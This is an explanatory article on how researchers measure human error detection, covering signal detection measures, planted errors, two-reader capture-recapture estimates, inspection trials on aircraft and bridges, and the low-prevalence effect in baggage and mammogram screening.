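# How often people catch errors when they inspect, proofread and double-check

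## How the detection of errors is measured

Inspectors examine machined parts and bridges, security officers search X-ray images of luggage, proofreaders read pages before they go to print, pharmacists compare filled prescriptions with the doctor's order, and programmers review one another's code. People now also check text and code written by AI systems. All these checkers miss some errors, and in many of these trades researchers have measured how many. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and how they knew which errors were present.

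### Rates

The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of existing errors that a checker finds. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. A checker can also mark correct work as wrong, which is a false alarm. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* illustrates the possibilities with a radiologist who looks for a tumour on a CT scan. If there is a tumour, the radiologist either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If there is none, reporting one is a false alarm and reporting none is a correct rejection.

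Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain an error. Together with the detection rate it gives the number of residual errors, those still present after the check:

residual errors = items × prevalence × (1 − detection rate)

A low count of errors left after a check may reflect good work before the check more than good checking. If 2% of 10,000 invoices have one wrong amount each, a clerk who catches 80% of the wrong ones leaves 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 40 errors out of 200. If only 0.2% of the invoices were wrong, a clerk who catches just half of them would leave 10.

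If a clerk checks 1,000 invoices, 100 of which are wrong, and misses 30 of the wrong ones, the clerk has missed errors in 3% of all the invoices but in 30% of the wrong ones. The first rate is lower because it also counts the 900 correct invoices, which had no errors to miss. Radiology has two very different error rates for the same reason.

The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an item. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* compared two ways of running a hospital's computerized ordering system. For the same errors, the rate per patient-day was twice the rate per ordered medication, because a single wrong drug made the patient's whole day count as wrong.

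### Sensitivity and criterion

Someone who flags every item will find every error, so a detection rate alone does not show how good a checker is. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a checker can tell faulty items from sound ones and how readily the checker reports a fault.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the idea as follows. Each item leaves the checker with an impression of some strength that something is wrong. Faulty items leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap: some faults look harmless and some sound items look odd. The checker reports a fault whenever the impression exceeds a certain level, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from faulty items and the average from sound ones, in standard deviations. The measure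 c gives the position of the criterion relative to the neutral point where the two distributions cross. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A positive c means the checker is reluctant to report errors, and a negative c means the checker is eager to.

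In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. If the same person, with the same eyesight and knowledge, becomes more cautious and c rises to +1 while d′ stays at 2, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 2.3%. Given 10,000 items of which 100 are faulty, this person would find 93 faults and wrongly flag about 3,050 sound items before the change, and would find 50 faults and wrongly flag about 225 sound items after it. Which result is preferable depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do.

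Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a changing criterion, which needs different remedies than falling sensitivity would. They also recall that in 1949 Garland, then president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was disturbing and puzzling until differing criteria turned out to be part of the cause. Radiologists were then told to go through all images with a low criterion and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

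The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded ratings of confidence rather than yes-or-no answers. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the criterion.

### Planted errors

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors were present, including the ones nobody found. The most direct way is to insert a known number of errors into otherwise sound material, give it to checkers and count how many they find. Researchers can give many checkers exactly the same errors and choose how serious or subtle those errors are. The surrounding material must be sound, because a checker who spots a real error that the researcher didn't know about will be recorded as raising a false alarm.

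Researchers can also use planted errors to estimate the number of natural ones. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) trace this method in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*). If testers find 40 of 50 planted defects, their detection rate is 80%. If they also find 24 natural defects, the program probably held 24 / 0.8 = 30 natural defects.

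That only works if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, and the evidence on this is mixed. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and colleagues argued in 1984 that seeded defects are much easier to find. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) reported instead that faults people had seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But that study detected faults by running test cases on the program, so its result may not apply to human readers. It seems safest to assume that the bias depends on who planted the errors and how.

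One partial remedy is to plant real mistakes. Briand and colleagues used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where the experimenters took requirements documents and put back defects that had arisen when the documents were first written or had come to light later in development. This method still leaves out errors that nobody ever found, which may well be the hardest to catch.

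Planted errors also tend to be far more common than natural ones. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that laboratory searches typically contain a target half the time, whereas prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so a test packed with errors will usually overstate the share a checker would catch in real work.

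People who know they are being tested also expect errors and may look harder for them. *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients*, a systematic review, similarly notes that nurses may make fewer errors when they know an observer is watching them work. A researcher can plant errors without telling anyone, but in live work a planted error could get through and do harm.

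### Better methods and later outcomes

Researchers can instead rely on natural errors and check the same work again with a more thorough method. Studies of hospital medicines do this by direct observation. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* describes an observer who follows the nurse, notes every dose given and afterwards compares the notes with the prescriptions. Incident reports are a much weaker source because people can only report errors they notice. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) cites a large comparison by Flynn and colleagues in which direct observation found more errors than either chart review or incident reports. The National Academies warn that published rates "depend dramatically" on the method of detection.

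The better method also misses some errors, and any error that both it and the checker miss is left out of the denominator. Suppose 100 errors are present, the better method finds 90, and the checker finds 60 of those 90 and no others. The study will report a detection rate of 67%, but the true rate is 60%.

Instead of inspecting a second time, researchers can wait for missed errors to come to light. A cancer is diagnosed some months after a radiologist passed a scan as clear, or users report a bug that the code's reviewers overlooked. For two of the NASA documents, the list of known defects came from the later phases of development. This method catches errors that no inspection would have revealed, but it is slow, and it counts only errors whose effects someone noticed and traced back. Some of the problems found later may also not have been visible, or even present, at the time of the check.

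### Comparing the finds of two checkers

Two people who check the same text separately can provide an estimate of the total number of errors, even when there are no planted errors, no better method to compare against and no time to wait for missed errors to surface. Suppose that A finds 30 errors and B finds 24, and that 20 errors are on both lists. A found 20 of the 24 errors that B found, or 83%. If A also found 83% of all the errors in the text, the total is 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. Together they found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 errors, so an estimated 2 remain.

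The mathematician George Pólya published this argument in a short note on proofreading in 1976, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) retraces it. Suppose the text contains e errors and the two readers detect each error with probabilities p and q. They will find about a = pe and b = qe errors, and if they work independently, both will find about c = pqe of the same errors. Then ab/c = (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e. Because p and q cancel out, the estimate doesn't require knowing how skilled the readers are. Plus Magazine's *Independence Day* (2003) derives the number of errors that neither reader found as (a − c)(b − c)/c, which here is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2.

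Klazar also gives a proof that Pólya left out. It shows that, for independent readers, the chance that the estimate is off by more than any given percentage shrinks towards zero as the number of errors grows. The guarantee is loose, and for readers as good as A and B it requires roughly 9,500 errors to ensure, with 95% probability, that the estimate is within 20% of the true value.

According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekhar found the formula before Pólya, in 1949, for estimating births and deaths, and biologists know it as capture-recapture. They use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The formula fails if the two lists have no entries in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's version for small samples, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* applies to two registers of patients, avoids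 this by adding one to each count. In the proofreading example it gives (31 × 25)/21 − 1, or 35.9 errors, with a 95% interval of 3.5 either way.

That interval is based on the assumption of independence, which is the weak point. If the text also contains 14 errors too subtle for either A or B to see, the counts of 30, 24 and 20 do not change and the formula still gives 36, but the true total is 50.

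Less extreme differences in difficulty have the same effect, even when the two checkers don't communicate. Suppose there are 80 errors, 40 obvious and 40 subtle, and each checker catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each finds 44, and on average 34 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 44 × 44 / 34, or about 57. Together the checkers have found 54, so the estimate implies that about 3 errors remain, when 26 do. Nearly all the errors found by both are obvious ones, and the large overlap makes both checkers seem more thorough than they are.

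Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, made this objection to models in which every misprint is equally easy to catch. Most readers will spot "adn" sooner than a slip in a long German journal title, and either of those sooner than a wrong cross-reference to an equation. Tierney took an average detection rate of 90% and let it vary from one misprint to the next. After two readings, twice as many errors remained as the equal-difficulty model predicts, and after four readings 22 times as many. (The letter gives the spread as 5 percentage points, but the parameters in its table work out at about 10. With a spread of 5 the factor after four readings would be about 3.)

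The overlap between two checkers' misses can matter more than the number each makes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which treats AI models as the readers, gives the example of two readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. At these rates, both fail on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 5% if the better reader fails only where the other does too.

The estimate can also be too high when checkers specialize, so that each tends to find what the other misses. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that at least three sources are needed to assess whether two of them depend on each other. False alarms also raise the estimate, because one checker's false alarm rarely appears on the other's list. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost"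 animals that a misread genetic sample adds to a wildlife count and that are never caught again. If B's list had contained 6 false alarms in addition to the 24 real errors, the estimate would have been 30 × 30 / 20 = 45.

With real checkers, shared misses seem to have the larger effect, making the estimates too low. Briand and colleagues tested the method on the NASA data, in which software professionals had each read a requirements document with between 15 and 29 known defects. They formed the possible pairs of inspectors for each document and compared the estimates with the known totals. The median estimate was 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. They advise against relying on fewer than four inspectors and recommend a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

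## Inspectors of manufactured parts, aircraft and bridges

Manufacturers that cannot tolerate faulty products often have people look at every unit, which they call 100% inspection. According to a popular rule of thumb, these inspections find about 80% of the defects. People usually credit the rule to Joseph Juran, who wrote a standard handbook on quality control and had written about inspectors' errors as early as 1935.

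The attribution is poorly supported. In *100% Inspection*, a thread on a web forum for quality managers, RCW asked for the source of the figure after hearing it from an auditor, and nobody could cite one. One person replied that it came from a study of complicated circuit boards, but gave no reference and objected to applying it to simple jobs such as checking that refrigerators are red. Lean Journey's blog post *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* reports that Juran's own studies gave 87%. Juran measured an inspector's accuracy as the detection rate and counted missed defects by inspecting the same units a second time. Defects missed both times would make such a figure too high.

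The 80% figure is close to what researchers have found. Judi See, a human factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s in Sandia's *Visual inspection* (2012). Her *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) summarizes the review, reporting that error rates of 20% to 30% are common, misses are more frequent than false alarms, and no defect is found by every inspector. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), by See, Drury and colleagues, takes the 20% to 30% figure from a 1975 publication by Drury and Fox. It puts the lowest achievable error rate at about 1 in 1,000, and only for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. These summaries do not separate misses from false alarms, so they correspond only approximately to a detection rate of 70% to 80%.

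In *Studies of Visual Inspection*, a 1973 paper on microchip inspection, inspectors accepted 23% of the faulty chips and rejected 2% of the sound ones. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8 and a criterion (c) of about +0.7, so these inspectors could tell good chips from bad quite well but were reluctant to reject them. In a batch of 10,000 chips with 500 faulty ones, they would accept 115 faulty chips and reject 190 good ones.

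So 80% is a reasonable first guess for practised inspectors of small parts, but a poor one for many other jobs. See and colleagues put detection at around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which inspectors look for surface cracks that a dye has made visible, and detection was far lower in some of the bridge inspections below.

### Searching and deciding

Colin Drury, who studied industrial inspection for decades at the State University of New York at Buffalo, models inspection as two stages. The inspector first searches the item for possible faults, then decides whether each one is a real fault. The inspector can miss a fault at either stage.

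During the search, the inspector's eyes pause on one spot, then jump to another, taking in almost nothing during the jump. Each pause, called a fixation, covers only a small area, the visual lobe. Researchers draw the lobe's edge where the chance of detecting the target has dropped to 50%. The lobe is larger for big, high-contrast defects than for small, faint ones. A defect never falls inside the lobe if the inspector runs out of time before reaching it or follows a habitual path that bypasses it.

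As a simplified example of how the stages combine, suppose that fixations land at random and each gives the inspector a 2% chance of noticing a particular scratch. The chance of having noticed it after n fixations is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% after 50 fixations and 87% after 100. The second 50 add much less than the first 50 because many of them land on areas the inspector has already covered. If the inspector then judges 90% of the noticed scratches to be faults, the detection rate after 100 fixations is 0.87 × 0.9, or 78%. A more suspicious inspector could catch some of the scratches misjudged at the decision stage, but none of those missed in the search.

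False alarms also require both stages, since an inspector must notice a harmless mark and then misjudge it. Longer inspection should therefore produce more hits and more false alarms. See and colleagues report this trade-off, citing See's 2015 article on precision parts.

The parts See chose for that experiment show why the decision can be hard. They were foil tabs from components that a weapon depends on for both detonation and safety. Inspectors from nuclear weapons sites looked for creases and folds, tears and punctures, deformed marks where the foil had been staked down, and doubtful features such as fingerprints or ragged edges. A fold that extends beyond the lead is acceptable if it is small and a defect if it is larger, so an inspector can see the fold and still pass a bad tab.

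Drury reports that across 11 data sets, the two-stage model's predictions correlated with actual hits and false alarms at better than 0.8 in all but one case. That is good support for the model, but a high correlation shows only that predictions and results rise and fall together. The model could still consistently overestimate how well inspectors perform.

In practice, inspectors seem to miss more defects while searching than while deciding whether what they have found is a defect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) videotaped 12 inspectors from four airlines as each spent two days on ten tasks, many on a real Boeing 737. For most of the inspectors, search explained more of their performance than decision did, according to the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Some inspectors used the job card, the written instructions for a task,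 only to see which area to cover, while others used it to work out where cracks were likely. The FAA lists the use of job cards among the main factors associated with performance.

### Two trials on bridges

US states also use visual inspection to monitor their highway bridges. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies on seven bridges. In routine inspections, inspectors rate the condition of a bridge's main parts on a scale from 0 to 9. According to FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), inspectors gave the same part as many as five different ratings, and only about 68% of ratings can be expected to fall within one point of the average. A few inspectors rated piers on bridges that had none, and 23 rated the top of one bridge's deck even though less than 5% of its surface was visible.

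Another of the tasks, unlike these ratings, had right answers from which to calculate a detection rate. Forty-two inspectors examined part of a steel bridge closely, from a lift and a ladder, taking 75 minutes on average. It had two planted defects, a crack at a small weld and a rivet without its head. Three inspectors (7%) found the crack and two (5%) found the rivet. The same inspectors did well on damage spread over the whole structure. All 42 reported the failing paint, and 98% reported the corrosion.

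The record of what they looked at suggests that many of these misses happened because the inspectors didn't search thoroughly. Only half of them checked the rivets on the bottom flanges in the area they reached by lift, and 31% did so in the area they reached by ladder. Fewer than half used a flashlight, though it was fairly dark under the bridge. Still, the 7% detection rate is for one crack and the 5% rate is for one rivet, and either may have been unusually hard to find.

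Researchers at Purdue University later ran a trial with many more defects, reported in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019). They used a steel frame that imitated a two-span highway bridge, with short girder sections and plates hanging about 25 feet above the ground. Most of the inspectors came from state transportation departments or private firms. The inspectors wore safety equipment and worked from a man-lift, with wooden braces in their way as on a real bridge.

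| Inspection | Inspectors | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Painted steel, close up | 30 | 65% |
| Weathering steel, close up | 11 | 11% |
| Whole frame, from the ground | 11 | 4% |

The researchers abandoned the second and third of these after 11 inspectors. Some of the cracks could not be seen from the ground. Weathering steel is left unpainted and forms a protective layer of rust, which gradually grew over the cracks. On a real bridge, traffic would keep opening the cracks, so 11% is probably too low for weathering steel in service.

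The 147 painted steel specimens had 70 cracks, and an inspection took just over four hours. The best inspector found 60 cracks and the worst 22. False alarms ranged from 14 to 268 and averaged 90, so about two out of three reported cracks weren't there. The false alarms include "possible" cracks that an inspector marked for follow-up, which Campbell and colleagues counted because following them up costs money. The inspectors who raised the most false alarms did not find more cracks. If inspectors had differed only in how readily they reported a crack, hits and false alarms would have risen together, so they must also have differed in how well they could tell a crack from a harmless mark.

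Inspectors' detection rate at work may be even lower than 65%. These inspectors knew they were being tested, and there was almost one crack for every two specimens. Most said they had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter.

### Detection probability and crack length

The average detection rate for 70 cracks depends on which cracks the researchers chose. Engineers therefore prefer a probability-of-detection curve, which shows how the chance of finding a crack changes with its length. To draw one, they record a 1 for each crack an inspector found and a 0 for each one missed, then fit a rising curve to the results. Campbell and colleagues had 2,100 results, because 30 inspectors each looked for 70 cracks.

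Two points usually summarize the curve. Inspectors find half of the cracks of length a50 and 90% of those of length a90. On the painted steel, a50 was 1 inch and a90 was 5½ inches, so an average inspector would miss five of ten 1-inch cracks and one of ten 5½-inch cracks.

These two points are enough for a rough estimate at other lengths. Campbell and colleagues used a log-odds model. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of detection rises in a straight line with the length a:

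ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁a

The odds of detecting a 1-inch crack are 1 to 1, and the logarithm is 0. At 5½ inches the odds are 9 to 1, and the logarithm is 2.2. The slope b₁ is therefore 2.2 / 4.5, or 0.49 per inch, and b₀ is −0.49. For a 3-inch crack the formula gives −0.49 + 3 × 0.49 = 0.98, which corresponds to a detection probability of 73%. For the mix of crack lengths on the course, the formula predicts that an average inspector would find 46 or 47 of the 70 cracks, and the actual average was 46.

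The curve is less precise than it looks. Engineers normally calculate a 95% confidence bound for a90, but Campbell and colleagues could not because the inspectors differed too much. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones, and leaving them out lowers a90 to 4½ inches. The original a90 is also slightly longer than the longest crack on the course, which measured 5⅜ inches.

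Other things besides length also affect whether inspectors see a crack. None of the 30 inspectors found one 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld, while 23 of them found a ½-inch crack at a rivet hole. Inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find a crack at a rivet hole than a crack of the same length of either of the other two kinds. The researchers had cut the rivet-hole cracks with a wire instead of growing them by repeated loading, and these cracks made up 17 of the 24 shortest. So inspectors would probably find fewer than half of real fatigue cracks an inch long.

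One task in the aircraft trial was to look for cracks growing from beneath rivet heads. For 11 of the 12 inspectors, a90 was between 0.16 and 0.36 inch, and for the twelfth it was 0.91 inch. The bridge inspectors' a90 was at least 15 times as long as that of most aircraft inspectors. The trials differed in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the aircraft inspectors had much less to search because they knew that any crack would start at a rivet.

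Inspectors who did well on one of the aircraft tasks did not necessarily do well on the others. So an airline could not identify its best inspectors with a single test, and a detection rate from one kind of inspection is weak evidence about another, even for the same person.

### Time, experience and training

More time helps inspectors, but only a little. In the Purdue trial, each extra minute was associated with a 0.06 percentage point higher chance of finding a crack, or about 4 points for an extra hour. In the aircraft trial, the more deliberate inspectors also did better. In the microchip study, a sixfold change in inspection speed was associated with a less than twofold change in accuracy. The FAA cites an industrial experiment in which people who had to work faster rejected more items, both good and bad. They seem to have lowered their threshold for rejecting an item, rather than become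 worse at telling good items from bad.

The bridge and aircraft trials did not assign inspectors to different time limits, so it is hard to tell whether spending longer helped them find defects. FHWA found that inspectors who reported the severely corroded rivet heads had spent 84 minutes on the bridge, compared with the overall average of 75, and said they felt more rushed. Inspectors who find something have more to examine and write down, which could explain both the extra time and the feeling of being rushed.

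Studies conflict on whether experience helps. Aircraft inspectors with more years in aviation performed better, but in the Purdue trial each additional year of bridge inspection was associated with a detection rate 0.2 points lower. The studies had 12 and 30 inspectors respectively, so neither result is strong. It still seems safe to conclude that experience doesn't guarantee good performance. The Purdue researchers found so few predictors of performance that they recommended a practical test for every inspector.

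See lists training among the main ways to improve inspection, together with better procedures and equipment, though the evidence for it is mixed. In the Purdue trial, inspectors who had taken more courses found slightly more cracks, but the FAA's review mentions evidence that trained inspectors search no better than untrained people. The content of training may matter more than the amount. See and colleagues cite a study in which novices got better at finding defects in a virtual aircraft after watching where an expert looked. The Purdue researchers added a session in which inspectors see and touch real fatigue cracks, because existing courses taught them where to look but not how to look.

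At a plant in Kansas City, See observed inspectors using several procedures meant to make the search easier. They looked for one kind of defect at a time, compared parts with physical standards and took breaks from inspecting. Laboratory findings give some support to the first procedure, since people usually search more slowly when they are looking for several possible targets.

### Machines and second inspectors

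Machines can do part of the inspection. Drury and Sinclair tested an automated system on jet engine bearings in 1983 and found that neither it nor unaided people did the job well. In 1993, Hou, Lin and Drury found that combinations of people, sensors and computers usually did better than any one of them alone. By 2017, the Kansas City plant had improved its inspection of flat surfaces with automated cameras but did not yet trust them with three-dimensional parts. These results are too old to show how inspectors compare with current machine vision, but they suggest that a machine could sensibly do the searching and a person the deciding. See and colleagues warn that a person who only supervises a machine may stop paying attention.

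The older remedy is to inspect everything twice. If two inspectors each find 80% of the defects and their misses are independent, at least one of them finds 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). One participant in the forum thread about Juran correctly calculated that, of 100 defects, 20 remain after the first inspection and 4 after the second. Another multiplied 0.8 by 0.8 and concluded that two inspectors find only 64%, which is actually the share that both of them find. The auditor who had passed on the 80% figure also claimed that detection drops to 60% when three inspectors know about one another. The thread contains no data to support this, only the plausible worry that each inspector will leave the work to the others.

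The Purdue results show that inspectors' errors can be far from independent even when they work alone. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, which were ¾ inch, 1¾ inches and 3¼ inches long. If each inspector had had an independent 65% chance of finding each crack, the chance of all 30 missing a particular one would have been 0.35³⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Even at the worst inspector's detection rate, it would have been less than 1 in 60,000.

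## Why rare targets are missed more often

The bridge inspectors in the Purdue trial encountered cracks far more often than in their ordinary work. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment on how the frequency of targets affects the miss rate. Volunteers with no training as screeners looked for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage, in which objects overlapped as they do in a real bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) report in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

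Psychologists already knew that people watching for rare, brief signals often miss them. In this experiment, though, each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer chose to move on. The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

Such experiments have to be long. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, mentions 2,000 images at low prevalence and a few hundred at 50%. At a prevalence of 1%, 2,000 images contain just 20 tools. (Wolfe's article gives the lower prevalence as 2%, which would make it 40.)

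### Giving up sooner and demanding more evidence

In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert explained the effect with two thresholds, which roughly match the search and decision stages of Drury's model of inspection. The quitting threshold determines how long people search before they conclude that nothing is there, and the criterion determines how much evidence they need before they decide that something is a target. When targets become rare, people quit sooner and need more evidence, and both changes make them miss more targets.

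The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people usually answer "nothing there" faster and look at fewer objects in each image. People also fail to recognize rare targets that they look at directly, as Collins and Schmidt (2026) note in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*. When targets are very common, people raise more false alarms. They also keep searching when there is nothing to find, as Wolfe explained in a news release that ABC News quoted in *Why We Keep Looking and Looking for Lost Items* (2010).

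In signal detection theory, a change in the criterion alone can make a searcher miss many more targets. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c gives z(H) = d′/2 − c for hits and z(F) = −d′/2 − c for false alarms. Take a searcher with a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion, c = 0. The z values are 1.5 and −1.5, so the searcher misses 6.7% of targets and raises false alarms on 6.7% of harmless images. If c rises to 0.98 while d′ stays at 3, the z values become 0.52 and −2.48, so the searcher misses 30% of targets and raises false alarms on 0.7% of harmless images.

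Quitting sooner, by contrast, lowers the measured d′. Suppose the searcher keeps the neutral criterion but leaves a quarter of the targets and a quarter of the harmless lookalikes unexamined. The hit rate falls to 0.933 × 0.75, or 70%, so the searcher again misses 30% of the targets, but false alarms fall only to 5%.

| Searcher | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion, full search | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.0 |
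| Higher criterion, full search | 30% | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| Neutral criterion, search cut short by a quarter | 30% | 5.0% | 2.2 |

Raising the criterion for rare targets can be sensible. In 10,000 bags with 100 threats, the neutral criterion leads to 7 misses and about 660 false alarms, and the higher one to 30 misses and about 65 false alarms. If both mistakes are equally bad, the criterion should be higher still. With 99 harmless bags for each threat, total errors are lowest at a criterion of ln(99)/3, or 1.53, where the searcher would miss about half of the threats. The neutral criterion is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a bomb on an aircraft surely is, but people's search habits do not seem to adapt fully to such stakes.

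Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007). People who answer "nothing there" over and over may press that button again before they can stop themselves. When searchers could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. But Peltier and Becker report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) that other researchers failed to replicate this result, and that one of the original pair later published a paper in which the low-prevalence effect still appeared. Chen and Howe conclude in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that such slips explain misses in easy searches but not in difficult ones.

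### Radiologists and airport screeners

Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to care about a missed tool. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether specialists also miss rare targets in their real work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the routine screening work of 14 hospital radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an added case. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session lasting about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

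The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in routine work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were subtle, but seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

These rates correspond to a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic. Their d′ was also lower there, at about 1.4 instead of 1.8, as expected if they had stopped searching sooner. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. Interruptions or a heavier workload could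 still have added to the misses in the clinic. The clinic's 30% miss rate is also imprecise, because only one radiologist read each of the 50 cancers. They missed 15, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%.

Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening, since the 30% miss rate is in line with other estimates. That is a bold extrapolation from 50 hand-picked cancers, some of which earlier readers had missed.

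Wolfe and other colleagues also had newly trained US airport screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags, as Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, and the screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set. The improvement carried over to the fifth set, although threats were rare again.

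Practice might explain some of that, because the set with many threats came late. But Chen and Howe note that the screeners also became more willing to report a threat, which practice alone would not be expected to cause. Their sensitivity rose too. Evans and others had found a similar pattern among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

### The size of the shift and the part played by feedback

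A meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search with a target prevalence of 1% to 30% and one with a prevalence of 40% to 60%. Searchers' criterion for reporting a target was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rarer (95% interval about 1.5 to 2.1). The standard deviation measures how much searchers differ from one another, so the average person looking for rare targets was more reluctant to report one than roughly 96% of people looking for common ones.

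Sensitivity was only 0.13 standard deviations lower at low prevalence, a difference that could be due to chance. It may still fall in particular tasks, as it seems to have done in the mammogram study. Based on the pooled results, a new study could plausibly find anything from a drop of 0.9 standard deviations to a rise of 0.7.

The criterion shifted about half a standard deviation further for every ten percentage points added to the gap in prevalence. It shifted about as much for professionals as for novices, and neither the type of image nor a time limit made a reliable difference.

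The average of 1.8 is probably too high, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones, and the most precise studies found the smallest. This pattern often appears when researchers leave small studies with unimpressive results unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely reason. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the publications did not report enough data.

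When searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, the shift was almost one standard deviation larger than without feedback, though the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 standard deviations. If targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people probably learn to expect nothing. Feedback summaries after a whole block of images had no clear effect, but that evidence comes from a single publication.

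Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. The tasks were comparing unfamiliar faces, watching for road hazards and looking for cancerous blood cells. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that people who received no feedback shifted the other way, counting more borderline images as part of a category when it became rarer.

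Inspectors seldom learn immediately whether they have missed something, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity increases misses at work, as Caruso and colleagues point out. But radiologists also get little immediate feedback, and those in the mammogram study still missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. Most of the experiments used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and there is little evidence on prevalences below 1%, which are typical of cancer screening and baggage checks.

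### Radiologists who found the rare cancers

In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues found the opposite of the usual effect, with rarer targets missed less often. Ten radiologists and ten novices each searched 2,000 images of lungs for three kinds of abnormality. Harmless air pockets (bullae) appeared in 40% of the images, hazy spots that can be early cancer appeared in 8%, and cancers appeared in 2%.

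| Abnormality | Prevalence | Missed by radiologists | Missed by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Hazy spot | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the harmless, common abnormality most often. Nakashima and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' knowledge of which findings matter. As in other experiments, the novices missed rarer targets more often, but with ten people the differences could be due to chance.

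Participants in the experiment had little reason to stop searching early, because half of the images contained an abnormality. The abnormalities were also easy to see, and participants had to name what they found, which may have kept them from answering "nothing there" out of habit. So experts can probably avoid missing a rare, serious target when the images they search often contain something else. That is much easier than searching mammograms, nearly all of which are normal.

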